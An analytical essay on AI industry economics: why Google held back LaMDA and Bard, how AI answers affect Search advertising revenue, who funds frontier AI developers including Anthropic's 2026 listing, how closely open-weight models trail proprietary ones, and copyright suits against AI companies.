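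At first Google kept Bard separate from its main business. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told employees that Bard was "not search". In May 2023 Google showed an experimental version of Search that wrote a summary above the links, and a year later it began adding these summaries, now called AI Overviews, to ordinary results. In 2024 it renamed Bard Gemini, after the models it then ran on. In 2025 it added AI Mode, a version of Search that works like a chatbot.

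### Why Google waited

Google's managers have mostly attributed the delay to the risk to the company's reputation. When employees asked at a staff meeting in December 2022 whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, answered that the company had much more "reputational risk" in giving people wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo reports that Dean and Pichai worried about how a chatbot's mistakes could affect the rest of the company.

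Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, gave a similar account after leaving Google, when he had less reason to defend the decision. He said in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that the company thought hard about anything that could damage its reputation. There was a precedent for such damage in 2016, when Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within hours because it was producing racist messages.

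In other accounts, the errors themselves were the main obstacle. Krawczyk had wanted to use LaMDA to improve Google Assistant, the company's voice helper, but told Kahn that LaMDA's tendency to invent facts held the idea back. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said in February 2023 that nobody wants to release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things", according to DP Tribune's *Alphabet chairman John Hennessy explains why Google was hesitant* (2023). Pichai was still giving this explanation in 2026, when he said in a podcast interview that Google had built a chatbot like ChatGPT and withheld it over quality and safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026).

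Errors cannot have been an absolute bar to release, because Bard still gave false answers when Google launched it. One of the contractors who rated its answers told the Washington Post that they got as little as five minutes to judge a detailed reply. LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed* reports Pichai's more specific point that Google's early models had not had enough training on human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. That is probably true, since such training was one reason ChatGPT wrote so fluently. But Google found raters within months of facing a competitor, and it could have hired them in 2021.

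ChatGPT changed the public's tolerance for mistakes. Krawczyk said that Google had been waiting for a signal that people were ready for a very convincing chatbot, and began to see one in the autumn of 2022. TheWrap noted at the time that OpenAI would take criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google, and would teach people to be suspicious of chatbots.

Running cost gets less attention. The management scholar Philippe Silberzahn notes in passing, in *Is Google Victim of the Innovator's Dilemma with ChatGPT?*, that an ordinary search uses less machine time than an AI answer. The difference could have mattered a great deal for Search, which handled about 8.5 billion queries a day in 2023. If an AI answer had cost one cent more than a list of links, answering every query that way would have added about $31 billion a year in costs, roughly a fifth of what Search earned in 2022. A separate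 chatbot with far fewer users would have cost much less, so expense is a better reason for keeping AI out of Search than for keeping LaMDA private.

The remaining explanation is that Google feared for its advertising business. Showalter and Edelson accept that Google's leaders worried about its reputation, but argue that a chatbot was also hard to tie to search and advertising, which "deepened Google's incentive to withhold it". They call this economically rational, since a firm that already holds nearly the whole search market has few customers left to win from competitors. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, made a similar point in 2022, saying that if Google simply answered every question, people would have less need to return and click around.

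Showalter and Edelson rely on news reports and Google's incentives for this part of their case. They cite nothing like the memos that revealed Standard Oil's plans for Santopour or AT&T's reasons for dropping the answering machine. They concede in a footnote that their argument depends on how close Google's leaders believed language models were to search.

Google's caution also extended to products that had little to do with search advertising. The company did not preview its tools for drafting emails and documents until March 2023, although these would have taken nothing from Search. Fear for advertising cannot explain that delay, but worry about reputation or plain slowness could. Several former employees describe slowness. Praveen Seshadri, who left in 2023, blamed a lack of urgency on "a money-printing machine called 'Ads'" whose growth hid every other failing. Another former employee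 told Kahn that managers expected a new idea to make such a large difference that hardly any qualified. This resembles the neglect Christensen described in well-run firms.

Advertising may therefore have slowed Google without anyone deciding to protect it. Google earned $160 billion a year from Search and could wait for a better chatbot, while OpenAI had no such income and so had a strong reason to release an imperfect one. The date of Bard's launch does not show which explanation is right, because ChatGPT's release had already made a flawed chatbot less embarrassing and meant that holding one back no longer protected search revenue.

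### Was it shelving?

*Did the technology work at a price people would pay?* LaMDA convinced Lemoine, a Google engineer, that it was sentient, and he later predicted that it "would smoke ChatGPT". People took to ChatGPT at once despite faults much like LaMDA's, but they were using it free, so its early popularity doesn't show that they would have paid for it. If Pichai is right about the missing training, LaMDA was also less ready than Lemoine thought.

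Google's managers clearly knew after November 2022 that the language model threatened existing sales, but the evidence that they knew earlier is thin. In 2017 the transformer must have looked mainly like a better way of processing language, which would help the products Google already sold. Even in 2022, Krawczyk was thinking of LaMDA as an improvement to Assistant.

Google chose not to sell or license its finished chatbots, and Pichai says so himself, which is rare among the managers in these histories. The company did give away the underlying method.

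Google let others bring the language model to market when it published the transformer architecture in 2017. AT&T had likewise shared the transistor, but the transistor's main uses lay outside AT&T's business, whereas competitors could use the transformer against Google's most profitable product. Even without the paper, the researchers who left Google would have taken much of the knowledge with them, as Xerox's did.

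So Google did not keep the public waiting long for a chatbot. ChatGPT came out eighteen months after Google announced LaMDA and almost three years after it announced Meena. Those intervals are upper limits on the delay Google caused, because neither chatbot was necessarily fit for general use when Google first described it. The case mostly resembles the receipt company that kept its device in-house, but it also has much in common with the one that judged the device unready.

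Showalter and Edelson's second criticism is that Google, once forced to act, tied language models to its existing products instead of creating new ones. This was fair in 2024, when Google was adding Gemini to Search, Photos and its office software, but it fits less well now. Google sells its models to other companies through its cloud business, and the Gemini app works without Search. Showalter and Edelson also warned that Google rented out time on its AI chips but did not sell them. Bank of America now expects Google to sell $75 billion worth of the chips to outside customers in 2027.

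### The forecasts of 2023

Within hours of ChatGPT's release, users called it "a Google killer". Alphabet's shares fell 12 per cent over the next five weeks. Silberzahn advised Google's executives to study the innovator's dilemma to avoid ending up like Kodak. An industry analyst told Kahn in July 2023 that "search as we know it will disappear". In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 650 Americans that May, 60 per cent of those aged 16 to 34 preferred asking ChatGPT to searching with Google.

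Google's share of the search market had risen slightly, to 93.1 per cent, since Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, whose share stayed at 2.8 per cent. But Google was far behind in chatbots. In June 2023, Bard's website had 142.6 million visits and ChatGPT's had 1.8 billion.

By October 2026 Pichai could report that the Gemini app had a billion users, up from the 950 million a month that PPC Land had reported in July. Alphabet's results for the third quarter, most of them taken here from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), look nothing like Kodak's decline:

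| July to September 2026 | $ billion | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 127.58 | Up 25% |
| Search and other revenue | 63.35 | Up 12% |
| Cloud revenue | 30.71 | Up 103% |
| Cloud operating income | 11.12 | Up from 3.59 |
| Operating income, whole company | 40.58 | Up 30% |
| Gain or loss on shares in other companies | −8.66 | Gain of 10.73 |
| Net income for ordinary shareholders | 26.17 | Down 25% |

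At its current rate, Search alone earns about $250 billion a year, over 50% more than in 2022. The analyst who said that Search as we know it would disappear was partly right, since Google now answers many queries itself, but Search revenue has grown.

The drop in net income has little to do with Search. Alphabet lost money on its shareholdings after a large gain the year before, a swing of about $19 billion before tax. Without that swing, which was more than twice the fall in profit, profit would have risen.

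Investors were still alarmed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*, reports that Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.6 per cent the next day, the largest one-day fall since the company listed in 2004. Search revenue had grown by 19 per cent in the first quarter and 17 per cent in the second, and analysts had expected 15 per cent in the third. Bank of America's analysts estimated that the share price valued Search at about ten times its earnings, compared with 18.7 times for large American companies as a group.

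The share price also reflects worries unrelated to cannibalisation. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment in the quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, and paid out $9.1 billion more cash than it took in. An investor who thought Search was safe could still have sold the shares because of this.

Kodak's history suggests that the billion Gemini users do not cleanly refute the forecasts. Kodak's digital cameras sold well but never made money the way film had, and Google's new products also have to earn money as well as attract users. The cloud figures are encouraging because they show that Google has a profitable use for its chips and models outside Search, as Fujifilm had for its chemistry outside film. It is less clear whether AI answers can earn what a page of links earned.

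### Advertising next to an answer

Google sells places among the links on an ordinary results page, and advertisers generally pay when somebody clicks. Someone looking for running shoes has to click on a link to find a pair, and a paid link is often as useful as an unpaid one. An AI answer may tell the same person which three pairs suit flat feet and leave nothing to click on. It also has less room for advertising than a list of links.

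Elizabeth Reid, who ran Search, described Google's options to Kahn in 2023. Google could put advertisements around the answer or write them into it, but if it wrote them in, it would have to make clear which parts were paid for. OpenAI charged $20 a month instead, but subscriptions were unpromising for Google because its users were used to searching for free. In the Bloomberg Intelligence survey, 93 per cent of respondents said they would not pay more than $10 a month for a chatbot.

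Google now places advertisements in both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and in October 2026 it said it was extending them worldwide for the first time. In July Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, called earnings on searches with AI Overviews encouraging. AI Mode is weaker, and Schindler admitted in October that it earned less per query than ordinary search and that this was one reason for slower growth, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). He did not say how much less it earned.

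The type of question may explain part of the gap. Schindler said that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", meaning that people ask them before they know what they want to buy. An advertiser will pay more to reach someone searching for "trail shoes size 9" than someone asking why their knees hurt after a run. But Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. Google can learn more from a longer question about what the person might buy.

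The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published the best-known measurement of clicks in July 2025. It found that people clicked on a traditional search result in about 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15 per cent when none did. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that people would have clicked on less anyway. The study also counted clicks on ordinary links, so it measures websites' loss of visitors and does not directly measure Google's revenue. In 2023, Microsoft's head of search had reported the opposite pattern, saying that users of Bing's chatbot were more likely to click on links than users of its traditional search. Microsoft was trying to reassure publishers at the time, and its chatbot was a different product from Google's summaries.

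*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks on Google's own sites and apps rose 8 per cent in the third quarter, and that the average price of a click rose 4 per cent. Together these account for the 12 per cent growth in Search revenue. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11 per cent and the price 4 per cent, which implies that clicks grew by 12 or 13 per cent in the first half. The slowdown in revenue growth therefore came entirely from clicks, because the price of a click kept rising at the same rate.

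Pichai said that the number of search queries was growing faster than at any time in the past five years. If that growth was above 8 per cent, Google got fewer paid clicks per search than a year earlier, as one would expect if people were reading answers instead of following links.

### How much of the slowdown is cannibalisation

Schindler also blamed the slowdown on currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. Bank of America's analysts attributed most of it to comparison with an unusually strong quarter a year earlier, and said that Google had described the shift towards AI Overviews as a small drag. They thought the drag was probably larger outside the United States, where Google was only starting to put advertisements in the summaries. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, is more pessimistic. It argues that use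 of AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue and that one of the causes Google gave for the slowdown is not temporary.

AI Mode can earn less per query than ordinary search and still add to Google's revenue if enough of its queries are new. Suppose 100 ordinary searches earn $100 and AI Mode earns 50 cents a query. People ask AI Mode 30 questions, of which 10 replace ordinary searches and 20 would not otherwise have been put to Google. Google now earns $90 from the remaining 90 searches and $15 from AI Mode, or $105 in total. If 20 of the 30 had replaced ordinary searches, it would have earned only $95. In general, AI Mode lowers Google's revenue when the share of its queries that replace ordinary searches is larger than its revenue per query divided by that of an ordinary search.

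Schindler said that the majority of AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning new. If so, AI Mode adds revenue as long as it earns at least half as much per query as ordinary search. Google has published neither figure, and has an interest in calling the queries new. The calculation also leaves out the cost of producing the answers.

A more basic difficulty is what to compare Search with. In 2022 Google competed mainly with Bing, but now people can ask ChatGPT or Claude the same question. Some of the searches that AI Mode replaces would have left Google without it, and keeping half the revenue from those is a gain. In Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), Chirag Shah, who teaches information science at the University of Washington, said that Google was cannibalising its own product, "but they have to because if they don't, somebody else will". Tom Davenport of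 Babson College thought in the same programme that the fall in the share price was an overreaction, because Google had usually found ways to make money from its new services.

The next few quarters should help distinguish these accounts. If the ads Google is adding to AI answers make those answers earn nearly as much as ordinary search, and Search revenue picks up, the slowdown came mostly from the change in format, as Davenport expects. If the earnings gap closes but revenue keeps slowing, Google is probably losing searches to competitors, and its own AI answers are not the main cause.

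## Who builds and pays for the most advanced AI

Google owns more than a tenth of Anthropic, even though the two compete for questions that people once typed into Search. Microsoft and Amazon have also invested in AI developers whose products compete with their own. A company's products alone are therefore not enough to predict whether it wants AI to arrive quickly.

### What each company stands to lose

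OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business when they started, so the replacement effect gave them no reason to wait. OpenAI still can hardly afford to hold back a product that customers would pay for. Its revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts its operating loss at about $10.9 billion. It therefore spent roughly two dollars for every dollar of revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its annualized revenue did not grow in October or November and that its quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below its own projections.

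Anthropic is in better financial shape. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's stock-market filing, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, and $131 billion of cash. It also puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for them.

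Both companies now have sales to protect, because each new model takes customers from the last one. This has not slowed OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, lists GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as separate releases between August 2025 and April 2026. The disk-drive makers Igami studied also moved faster when they feared that rivals would move first.

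The four large technology companies have older businesses, but much of what they spend on buildings and equipment is now for AI. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a regular tally of this spending (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Older business that AI might replace | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
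| Amazon | Some shopping, if AI agents choose the goods | $220 billion |
| Google | Search advertising | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Office software sold per user | $170 billion |
| Meta | Little so far | $135–145 billion |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing to AI developers, so they earn money from AI even when another company's model succeeds. Once they have built a data centre, they also have an incentive to keep it in use, because they cannot recover the money spent on it and idle chips bring in no revenue. AT&T's telephone network gave it a reason to put off new equipment, whereas these companies have a reason to promote AI, since their newest and most expensive equipment is useful mainly for AI.

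Nvidia has the simplest incentive. It sells most of the chips, so it gains when almost any company tries to build a bigger model. It recently bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

Meta and SpaceX pay for AI with income from their other businesses. Meta's income comes from advertising, which better models help it target. In 2024 it let anyone download Llama 3.1, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, earns its money from rockets and satellite internet. It also rents computing to a competitor, Anthropic, which pays xAI $1.25 billion a month according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the investor site Augment.

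Apple has built little of the most advanced AI. Its capital spending was about $13 billion in the financial year to September 2025, a small fraction of Meta's. In January 2026 it agreed to base the next version of its Siri assistant on Google's Gemini models. This looks like the strategy Gans described, in which an established firm lets others find out what works and then licenses it. If Apple wanted to delay AI to protect the iPhone, staying out would not work, because its rivals would carry on.

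Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026. Subtracting Fitzgerald's total for the four in the table leaves about $220–240 billion for the other five (Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). The four Chinese companies together are probably spending less than Amazon alone, though the two sources may count spending differently.

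The Chinese start-ups Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They have few foreign subscribers to lose. Giving models away also wins them users and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, publishes some models but sells access to others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus. Because open release is a commercial choice, a company may stop once it has more to sell.

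### Incumbents that own part of their challengers

Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onwards. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which in return gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's other computing contracts.

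Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made the terms of its backing unusually clear. The company sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the figures below are from Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
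| Share of Anthropic at listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Computing Anthropic must buy | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Amazon's gain is large because it lent money early, on notes it could convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News. Converting the notes it still holds would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent.

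Neither company can use its shares to shut down Anthropic or steer its research, because the shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general vote through a single special share, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board.

The financing terms also encourage growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. An investor that wanted to shelve Claude would be unlikely to offer more money for higher sales. Broadcom, which supplies chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash for chip rent. This lets Anthropic use far more computing than it could pay for today, and Broadcom gets its money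 back only if Anthropic does well.

Owning a stake in a rival can weaken a firm's incentive to compete, but Google's stake in Anthropic is too small to make it hold back. If Google wins a customer from Claude and the sale would have earned Anthropic a dollar of profit, Google loses about 13 cents as a shareholder. Anthropic's computing contract with Google adds less to this effect than one might expect, because Anthropic owes the minimum payments even if Gemini takes Claude's customers and the machines go unused.

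Google's stake in Anthropic is equally weak protection for Search. Suppose Claude answers a question that would have earned Google a dollar of profit, and Anthropic makes 50 cents from it. Google's share of the 50 cents is about 7 cents. It can avoid losing the rest of the dollar only by keeping its own products good enough that people do not leave.

### Hiring the founders and licensing the rest

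Since 2024, large companies have also paid to license start-ups' technology while hiring the founders and many of the staff. This gives them most of what they want without buying the start-up, so the deal may escape a merger review. The sums in the table are from press reports.

| Start-up and buyer | Date | Price | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Its chatbot, Pi, stayed online, but the company turned to business customers |
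| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | The app continued, relying more on other developers' models |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest of the company days later and kept selling the product |
| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $20 billion | Groq's cloud service continued, and Nvidia announced its own version of the chip |

These deals deserve some suspicion because each buyer had a competing product. Microsoft had the Copilot chatbot, Google had Gemini and its own coding tools, and Nvidia's chips compete with Groq's. Cunningham and colleagues found drug companies buying projects to end them when there was this kind of overlap.

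But none of the four deals caused a product to close, and the licences were not exclusive, so the start-ups could still use their technology or license it to others. The founders also joined the buyer at once, whereas few inventors in the drug acquisitions did. Google paid to rehire Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on its LaMDA chatbot before they quit.

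The most likely aim was to hire scarce researchers, but this can still reduce competition. Inflection and Character.AI both stopped trying to build the largest models, as did Adept, another start-up, after Amazon hired its leaders in June 2024. Their products survived, but there were three fewer independent developers of the largest models. This is closer to the defensive hiring described in the first section than to shelving, although nobody has published a memo showing that a buyer wanted to reduce competition. Britain's competition authority reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it in September 2024, partly because so few people used Inflection's chatbot, Pi.

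A large investor can also hinder the company it funds. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but the deal collapsed, reportedly in part because Windsurf did not want its technology to go to Microsoft, a competitor in coding tools whose contract gave it access to OpenAI's technology.

### How many rivals are close

Under Gilbert's argument about buying out rivals, a company's power to shelve an advance depends on how many other developers are close behind. Epoch AI's index gives a rough count for spring 2026. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart, differ by 8 points on it.

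| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

The margins of error for the leading models are about eleven or twelve points wide, so the order of the first four is uncertain. GLM-5.1, at the bottom of the table, scored almost exactly what GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. A longer list would include xAI, whose Grok 4 scored level with OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, and Amazon, which in December 2026 published Ergo, now the strongest American open-weight model. In the spring, four companies were at or very near the front, and at least five more were within about eight months of it.

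The leading companies also catch up with one another quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of the models Epoch lists when it came out on 18 November 2025. OpenAI passed it on 11 December, Google regained the lead on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI retook it on 5 March. The differences in score were small.

Open-weight models set a different kind of limit, because nobody can withdraw one after publishing it. The best of them on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it matched a score a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

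Other measurements give longer lags:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
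- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

Private tests probably compare models more accurately than public ones, since developers can train a model on questions they have already seen. After Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, recently made many of its tests secret, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, according to VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46.

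People may also use open-weight models less than the attention they get would suggest. Dax Raad, a software entrepreneur, estimated that one rack of Nvidia servers could have handled nearly all the traffic to DeepSeek's models on 27 October through OpenRouter, a popular service for developers, VnExpress reports. But OpenRouter is only part of the market, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

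### Whether one company could hold back an advance

A company that made a major advance and refused to sell it would probably delay public access by only months. At least three other companies are close enough to find something similar, and they are too expensive to buy, since Anthropic alone is worth about $1.5 trillion. Even if the company bought them, their researchers could leave. Developers also act as if they cannot hold back alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked for an exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together.

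The measured lags may understate how long a hidden advance would stay hidden, because they measure how fast others match a model that is on sale. Competitors can study such a model and train their own on its answers, but they could not do this with a model that never left the laboratory. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it to customers. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI does more and more of the research that produces the next AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A private model would speed up the firm's own research while the public waited. If this worked well enough, the leader could pull away, leaving fewer close rivals, as in the patent races where experience counts. The public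 scores do not show this happening yet, but it is the most likely way for one firm to gain the kind of control that AT&T once had over a technology.

### The companies that supply the computing

The number of AI developers may exaggerate their independence, because all of them need chips and data centres that few companies can provide. Anthropic itself warned in its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". These companies might put their own needs first when computing capacity is short, and they can see Anthropic's prices. About 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their marketplaces, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Its agreement with xAI is looser, since either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm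 InterCapital.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, then under Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into cloud companies' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, restrict other developers' access to computing and talent, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Britain's competition authority decided it had no power to investigate Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, or Microsoft's in OpenAI, as mergers. Khan told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

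These conflicts let suppliers seriously harm one developer by favouring another, but they are a weaker means of stopping a technology altogether. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so a refusal by one would hurt it without shutting it down. Developers have the fewest alternatives to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. TSMC could slow every developer at once, but it has no older product that AI would replace, and it too bought shares in Anthropic.

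Of Anthropic's suppliers, Google has the strongest combination of power and motive to cut it off, since Google rents out scarce chips and has Search to protect. But doing so would forfeit payments averaging about $16.5 billion a year and damage Google's $147 billion stake in Anthropic. Many Claude users would then switch to ChatGPT, which would not help Search.

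## Firms and professions that AI threatens

Google owns part of a company whose products threaten its own. Most businesses and professions that AI could hurt have no such stake, and they cannot shelve a technology they don't own. They can sue the developers, deny them data or access, ask legislators to limit AI, sell the developers a licence, or start using AI themselves. AT&T similarly fought MCI before regulators, although it also owned the lines that MCI needed.

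Many of the firms and professions that AI threatens also have complaints that have nothing to do with competition. A novelist whose book a company copied from a pirate site would have a grievance even if the company used it only to train a spelling checker. The same novelist may also fear that the company's chatbot will write novels. One way to tell whether the grievance or the fear matters more is to ask what would settle the dispute. Payment should satisfy someone who objects to unpaid copying, and a safeguard should satisfy someone who objects to a danger to the public. But someone who fears losing customers gains only if the AI stays off the market.

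### Copyright

UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia website, lists a count of 80 US copyright suits against AI companies by 7 February 2026. Many depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors, and the arguments over AI mostly concern two: whether the copier used the work for a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use, and whether the copying damaged the market for the original.

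Authors sued Anthropic for downloading books from two pirate libraries. In 2025 the judge ruled that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a general library from pirated copies was not, according to a summary by Contreras (2026). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts this at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the books by April. Some authors objected that the law allows up to $150,000 a book, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed.

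The authors gave up only their claims about past copying, and can still sue over what Anthropic's models write. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it has stated that it trained none of its commercially released models on them, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement therefore penalized Anthropic for the piracy but did not change Claude. The settlement cost Anthropic about eight days of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

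A second California judge ruled for Meta in 2025, but only because the authors suing it had argued their case badly. He thought training on books without permission would usually be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing books even if it copies none of the originals. Lawyers call this market dilution. A court that accepted this argument would be using copyright to protect authors from competition as well as from copying.

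The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. By early November 2026, news organisations were asserting rights in 10.8 million works in the case and waiting for a judge to rule on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). They argue that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles. OpenAI accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday" and has published extracts from 20 briefs that support its position. These include briefs from the US government, the early OpenAI investor Khosla Ventures, and Joshua Gans, the economist who argued that incumbents can sensibly wait.

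The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The difference matters commercially because a reader who gets an article's contents from a chatbot has no reason to visit the newspaper's site.

The Times does not object to AI companies using its work if they pay. In May 2025 it agreed to license its articles to Amazon, and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, had made a similar deal with OpenAI a year earlier. Licences also help protect publishers from competition, since a developer that must pay for news has less to gain by replacing it.

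### The start-up that could not get a licence

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court decision. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build an AI search tool for lawyers and asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the trial judge's 2025 ruling. Ross trained its tool on material that a contractor had derived from the headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

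On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges described the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, treats the decision as a warning to chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should not have protected the headnotes at all.

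The case is a weak guide to models trained on a very wide range of material, because Ross built a direct substitute for the service it had copied from. *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), which the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote before the appeal, reports that judges increasingly agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative.

Of all the suits, this one comes closest to suppression. The start-up did copy, but Thomson Reuters had refused it a licence to protect its own sales, and the start-up closed before any court decided the case. The public still got AI legal research from other companies, including Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million in 2023.

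### Amazon and the shopping agents

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for users. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a court barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

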